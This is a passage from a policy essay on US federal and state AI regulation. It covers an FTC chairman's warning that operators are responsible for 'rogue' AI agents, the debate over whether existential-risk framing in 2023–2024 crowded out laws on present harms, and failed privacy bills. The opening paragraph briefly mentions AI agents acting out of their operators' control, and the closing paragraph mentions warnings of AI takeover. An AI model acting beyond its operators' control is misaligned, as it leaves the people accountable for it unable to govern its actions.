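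He has also returned to a position similar to Bedoya's on AI agents that act on their own. In September 2026 he warned AI companies that the humans who operate "rogue" AI are responsible for it, according to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026). Fear of losing control of AI has thus led an official who doubted other uses of Section 5 to promise more accountability, though he has yet to show that he will enforce it.

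### The lost years

The people who cut federal enforcement after 2024 rejected existential-risk framing. The critics' best reply is that the framing had already diverted attention from present harms in 2023 and 2024, when the agencies had sympathetic leaders and senators were eager to legislate on AI. On this view, Washington spent much of that time on licences, summits and voluntary commitments for future models. Congress passed no binding law on present harms, so the agencies' work consisted largely of guidance, which their successors could quickly withdraw.

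The reply needs evidence that such a law could have passed. In July 2022, a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a privacy bill that would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required large companies to assess their algorithms. The full House never voted on it, largely because Californians objected that it would override their state's privacy law. This was before ChatGPT and the extinction statement. When sponsors tried again in 2024, they dropped the civil rights provisions, lost the support of civil rights groups, and still failed to win over House Republican leaders. Both attempts faced ordinary political obstacles, and concern about extinction was not prominent among them.

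Even a binding law might not have preserved enforcement. The ban on disparate impact in employment is binding, but the EEOC stopped enforcing it, because a president has a lot of control over what federal agencies investigate. A statute would have helped most if it had given injured people the right to sue, which Haven did not ask for in 2023.

Committee papers and staff emails from 2023 and 2024 could test the lost-years argument. The argument would be much stronger if sponsors had the votes to pass a bill on hiring software or chatbot injuries but set it aside to make time for frontier models. Evidence that such bills failed because of pre-emption, cost or party control would count against it.

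The states allow a broader comparison. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and around 1,400 in the first half of 2026, according to EPIC. A researcher could compare states that considered catastrophic-risk bills with similar states that did not, and check whether the first group then passed fewer laws on discrimination and consumer injury. California alone would be a poor guide because its legislature passes many laws on most subjects.

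The Congress that meets in January 2027 will provide another test of the critics' account of 2023. Warnings about an AI takeover are at least as prominent now as in 2023, and Democrats are preparing bills on both testing and liability. If they drop the liability bills to pass the testing bills, the critics' account will look much more plausible.
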